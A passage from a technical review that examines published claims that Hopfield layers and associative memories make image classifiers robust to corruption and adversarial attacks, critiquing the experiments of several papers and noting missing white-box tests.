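Attention in language models is often much less sharp than this. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens account for 90% of the attention weight in BERT, an early transformer. For many attention heads in the lower layers, it took more than half of the tokens. These heads average over many vectors, whereas one memory usually dominates in Krotov and Hopfield's n = 30 network.

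A Hopfield layer also multiplies its inputs by learned matrices before it computes overlaps. Two images that differ slightly in their pixels can therefore be far apart where the layer compares them. Moreover, the attacker does not always control the query. The three types of layer that Ramsauer and colleagues provide differ in this respect:

| Layer | Queries | Memories | What a change to the input affects |
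|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | Computed from the input | The input or a reference set | The queries, and often the memories too |
| HopfieldPooling | Learned and fixed | The input | The memories |
| HopfieldLayer | Computed from the input | Learned vectors or training data | The queries |

The usual description of a damaged state returning to a clean memory applies to HopfieldLayer, but in HopfieldPooling the attacker edits the memories themselves. Suppose the layer summarises 1,000 items that all have the same overlap with the query. If the attacker raises one item's overlap so that its product with β grows by 10, that item receives 96% of the weight.

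Sharpness can therefore help or hurt. Let the layer's output be an average of vectors with weights p, and hold these weights fixed. To move the output by a vector r, an attacker who may change all the vectors needs a total change with an L2 norm of at least

$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert_2}{\lVert p\rVert_2}$$

If one vector has all the weight, this equals the length of r. If 100 vectors share the weight equally, it is ten times as large. The advantage disappears if the budget limits each vector separately, because the attacker can then move all 100 by r. *PatchGuard* (2025), which uses transformers to locate anomalies in images, similarly argues that overly sparse attention makes attacks easier. On brain scans, its transformer lost less accuracy under PGD when attention was spread over more of the image. This contradicts the expectation that a steeper energy is safer in cases where the attacker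 can change what the layer retrieves.

Attacks can also target the layers around the Hopfield module. Ordinary vision transformers apply the Hopfield update repeatedly, yet *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one such model, DeiT-S, kept only 1.0% accuracy under PGD on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Many other parts of the transformer could be responsible, but the result shows that adding the update is not enough to protect a network.

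### Retrieval at test time on corrupted digits

Sargolzaei and Rueda (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Data Handling and Corruption Resistance via Modern Hopfield Networks*, placed a HopfieldPooling layer in front of a standard convolutional digit classifier, which they trained separately on clean digits. They trained the layer to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 from the MNIST training images. The layer has eight parallel heads, an inverse temperature of 0.25 and up to five updates. At test time, the classifier classifies both the original image and the layer's output, and the system keeps the more confident prediction.

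The test set was MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST test images. Average accuracy rose from 75.92% to 89.76%, while accuracy on clean digits fell slightly, from 99.04% to 98.87%. The last column shows how often the system used the prediction for the layer's output.

| Corruption | Classifier alone | With Hopfield layer | Layer's output used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.35% | 97.00% | 99.94% |
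| Glass blur | 39.66% | 89.79% | 97.69% |
| Motion blur | 47.40% | 90.82% | 99.43% |
| Impulse noise | 77.49% | 95.90% | 86.36% |
| Brightness | 82.66% | 96.98% | 99.84% |
| Translation | 47.42% | 44.36% | 39.15% |
| Average of the other nine | 92.20% | 92.40% | 44.5% |

The whole gain comes from the first five corruptions, with fog alone accounting for 5.5 of the 13.84 points. Average accuracy on the other ten falls by about 0.1 points.

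It is unclear whether retrieval from memory produced the gain. HopfieldPooling uses its input as the memory. If each image enters as one vector of 784 pixels, as the reported input size suggests, the memory holds a single pattern and the softmax always gives it a weight of 1. The layer is then a learned linear filter, apart from any normalisation. Ramsauer and colleagues' layers can normalise each pattern by subtracting its mean and rescaling it, which would cancel a uniform change in brightness without any retrieval. Sargolzaei and Rueda don't say whether they used this option.

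They compared the layer with a convolutional autoencoder trained on the same denoising task. The autoencoder barely improved the classifier, which they take as evidence that the Hopfield memories matter. But the autoencoder was a weak baseline. It compressed each image to 72 numbers, and its denoising error stayed near 0.022, while the Hopfield layer's reached 0.016 by the second pass through the training data. A linear filter with normalised inputs would be a more informative comparison.

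Other tests suggest that Hopfield retrieval alone does not handle brightness changes well. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes the overlap with each memory by c times the sum of that memory's entries, so brighter memories gain an advantage. *Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025) tested existing associative memories on random patterns with 64 entries. Their retrieval accuracy was below 60% when the corruption included such a bias, and below 20% when it included missing entries. The paper's proposed network, which learns how to measure similarity, retrieved the patterns almost perfectly in these settings.

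Shifting a digit causes a different problem because its strokes no longer line up with those in memory. *Associative Memories in the Feature Space* (2024) notes that rotating or translating an image is enough to trick memory models that compare raw pixels. Sargolzaei and Rueda instead attribute the lack of improvement on shifted digits to the classifier, because their example images show the layer reconstructing the digits correctly. Either way, the layer doesn't move a digit back to the centre. The feature-space models compare images after a neural network has turned them into more abstract vectors, which can make a memory tolerate rotation.

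MNIST-C contains fixed corruptions, such as fog and blur, rather than adversarial examples. The corruptions are the same for every classifier, whereas an attacker looks for the particular change that a classifier handles worst. In Thériault and Tantari's model of a dense Hopfield network, changes taken from a stored example did far more harm than random ones. Good results on MNIST-C are therefore little evidence of resistance to attack.

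The selection rule could even help an attacker, who only needs the more confident of the two predictions to be wrong. For example, if an altered 3 makes the classifier answer 8 with 99.9% confidence, and the layer's output restores the answer 3 with 99% confidence, the system answers 8. Rejecting inputs on which the two predictions disagree would be safer here too. Sargolzaei and Rueda write that their method can be combined with any adversarial defence, but they tested no such combination.

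### A defence for leaked models

Shin, Yun and Bae (2026), in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, propose a module for a company whose classifier has leaked. They insert it after the first activation layer and train it on adversarial images, leaving the classifier's own weights frozen. The module consists of two blocks, each of which changes the features x according to

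$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)-\varepsilon x+F(x(0))$$

W is a learned convolution, ε is a damping constant of 0.12, and F is a small learned function of the original features. Shin and colleagues motivate the design by saying that Hopfield dynamics pull corrupted features towards stable states. The right-hand side is indeed the downhill direction of an energy:

$$E(x)=\tfrac12\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)\rVert^2+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2-F(x(0))\cdot x$$

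But this energy is convex and has exactly one minimum for each image. Unlike a DAM, the module stores no patterns to retrieve. The minimum also depends, through F, on the features that the attacker has corrupted. The module may still learn to remove adversarial changes, but not by associative recall.

They also prove a limit on how much W can magnify a change, which is a factor of 3 for 3 by 3 pixel filters with their fixed scaling. But the module multiplies its final output by learned factors that the theorem does not restrict, and the rest of the classifier can magnify the change further.

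The attacker has all the weights of the leaked classifier but not those of the new module. In a transfer attack, they build adversarial images on the leaked copy and use them against the repaired version. The defender trains the module on adversarial images built on the same copy, so it is tested on attacks from the same source as its training data. This favours the module over the main baseline, adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole classifier using attacks on its current version.

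The table gives average accuracy on two groups of attacks, first for the best fine-tuned classifier and then for the module after 50 passes through the training data. The first group consists of the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second has four variants of the fast gradient sign method, most of them designed to transfer well. Shin and colleagues describe the attack budgets only as the default settings of a software library.

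| Dataset and classifier | Clean images | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 76.9% / 90.4% | 75.6% / 84.8% | 74.6% / 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 82.3% / 92.7% | 81.3% / 82.1% | 80.4% / 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, InceptionV3 | 57.7% / 74.5% | 55.5% / 68.2% | 54.1% / 66.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.0% / 72.5% | 57.1% / 57.0% | 55.6% / 46.1% |

The abstract reports the best case, 84.8% robust and 90.4% clean accuracy with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The module preserves clean accuracy much better than fine-tuning in all four rows, but its advantage under attack varies. With WideResNet, it does almost ten points worse than fine-tuning against the second group of attacks.

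The abstract also gives a gain of 6.2 points over fine-tuning, but the figures in the table differ by 9.2. The smaller number matches the module's accuracy after one pass, 81.8%, minus fine-tuning's best result. The paper also claims that the module needs only 5% of the training data to outperform standard adversarial training. After that much training, the module reached 74.7% with WideResNet and 74.2% with InceptionV3 against the first group on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning's best results were higher, at 75.0% and 81.6%, but required far more training.

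The 84.8% is not comparable with results on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, because RobustBench uses a much harder test in which the attacker has full access to the defended model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists CIFAR-10 defences that kept about 60% to 66% accuracy under AutoAttack in this white-box setting.

Shin and colleagues also simulated repeated leaks. Every three passes, the attacker received the current model, including the module, and the defender reset and retrained the module. Accuracy recovered quickly each time. In another test, the attacker combined up to 30 leaked versions, and a module trained on their averaged gradients remained stable. In these tests, the attacker always worked from an earlier version than the one in use. Shin and colleagues write that the method is also effective against white-box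 attacks given enough computing power for rapid resets, but they don't report accuracy when the attacker has the current module.

A realistic attacker could approximate that situation without another leak. They already have the frozen classifier, which makes up most of the defended system, and could train their own module on it with the published method, then attack the combination. The module's updates are differentiable, so PGD can use gradients computed through them. The experiments also lack a comparison with an ordinary convolutional module trained on the same adversarial images, which would show whether the Hopfield-type equation contributes anything.

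### Image reconstruction through a sign function

Lin and colleagues attack memory recall instead of classification. Their networks store between 50 and 500 photographs from the STL dataset and should return the original when given an altered copy. Their model, the convolutional restricted Hopfield network, encodes the image with convolutions. A sign function reduces every entry of the code to +1 or −1, a recurrent network with several layers repairs the code, and a decoder turns it back into an image. They compare this model with a modern Hopfield network and a predictive coding network, which recalls an image by repeatedly reducing its prediction errors.

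The attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.6 on a pixel scale from −1 to +1. This equals 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 tests. The score is the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the original photograph, so lower is better. The table shows results for three of the eight attacks on networks with 100 memories.

| Attack | Modern Hopfield network | Predictive coding network | Lin and colleagues' network |
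|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| PGD | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| Diverse-input version of the fast gradient sign method | 0.174 | 0.158 | 0.021 |

The new network's errors are much smaller in all eight attacks, but Lin and colleagues built all the adversarial images on a separate convolutional autoencoder, so the results measure resistance to transferred attacks. They explain that direct gradient attacks are less stable on recurrent and energy-based networks, and that a shared source lets them give every model the same images. PGD on the full new network would also receive no useful gradient, because the derivative of its sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined.

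A direct attack would not be difficult to design. An attacker could replace the sign function with a smooth one when computing gradients, much as Brendel and Bethge did with steep sigmoids. The attacker could also target only the encoder, which is differentiable, and flip the signs of the code entries closest to zero. The most dangerous target would be the code of another stored photograph, because the recurrent network would then help to complete the wrong memory.

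Lin and colleagues prove that the recurrent part cannot enlarge a change if its weights are semi-orthogonal, meaning the columns of the weight matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The proof does not cover the encoder or the sign function. If an entry of the code moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the sign function turns that change of 0.02 into a change of 2.

The argument that the recurrent network reduces noise does not apply to adversarial attacks. The network projects its input onto a subspace with m dimensions out of d. Random noise spreads evenly over all d dimensions, so on average only a fraction m/d of its squared length remains. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, the projection removes 90% of the squared length on average. But an attacker can choose a change that lies entirely within the subspace, which the projection does not reduce at all.

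The comparison also depends on how well the modern Hopfield network was set up. Lin and colleagues used the published Hopfield-layer software with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but they do not report the inverse temperature β or any search for a good value. The choice of β matters because, as they note, a modern Hopfield network approaches a search for the nearest memory as β grows.

A nearest-memory search should do very well on this task. Suppose two stored photographs have a root-mean-square difference of 0.6 per pixel value, and an attack changes every value by the full 0.6. The altered image is closer to the wrong photograph only if the cosine between the change and the difference of the two photographs exceeds 0.5. Changes made to disturb a separate autoencoder are unlikely to align that closely with the direction of another stored photograph.

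Random noise threatens a nearest-memory search even less. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the modern Hopfield network used as a baseline failed under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. At that noise level, a nearest-memory search would confuse the same two photographs, which have 96 by 96 values each, only if the noise deviated by 26 standard deviations in one direction. The baseline therefore probably failed because of its settings or training, and the table would have been more useful with a plain nearest-memory search included.

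Lin and colleagues removed the recurrent network to measure its contribution, but only under noise and masking. With 50 or 100 memories, the encoder and decoder alone did almost as well under noise, with errors of 0.0002 and 0.0004 compared with 0.0002 for the full model. The recurrent network helped more when images were masked or more memories were stored. For 500 photographs, it lowered the error under noise from 0.306 to 0.113. The table of attack results covers only 50 and 100 memories, so the small errors there may come more from the encoder and the sign function than from Hopfield dynamics.

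### Missing white-box tests

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses AutoAttack, or an attack designed for the specific defence, on a Hopfield layer, a Hopfield pooling module or an associative memory that cleans a classifier's input. Bogakovskaya and colleagues used PGD, but on classifiers that are themselves Hopfield networks.

The closest evidence comes from transformers. *QUEST* (2026) changes the attention formula in a small vision transformer and tests it with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, AutoAttack and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The modified attention was more robust than standard attention under all four attacks. It also improved the robustness of elliptical attention, an earlier variant that had gained robustness but lost some clean accuracy (71.53% compared with 72.50%). How a network compares queries with memories can therefore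 affect its robustness to direct attacks, but these experiments do not test whether adding a retrieval module protects an existing classifier.
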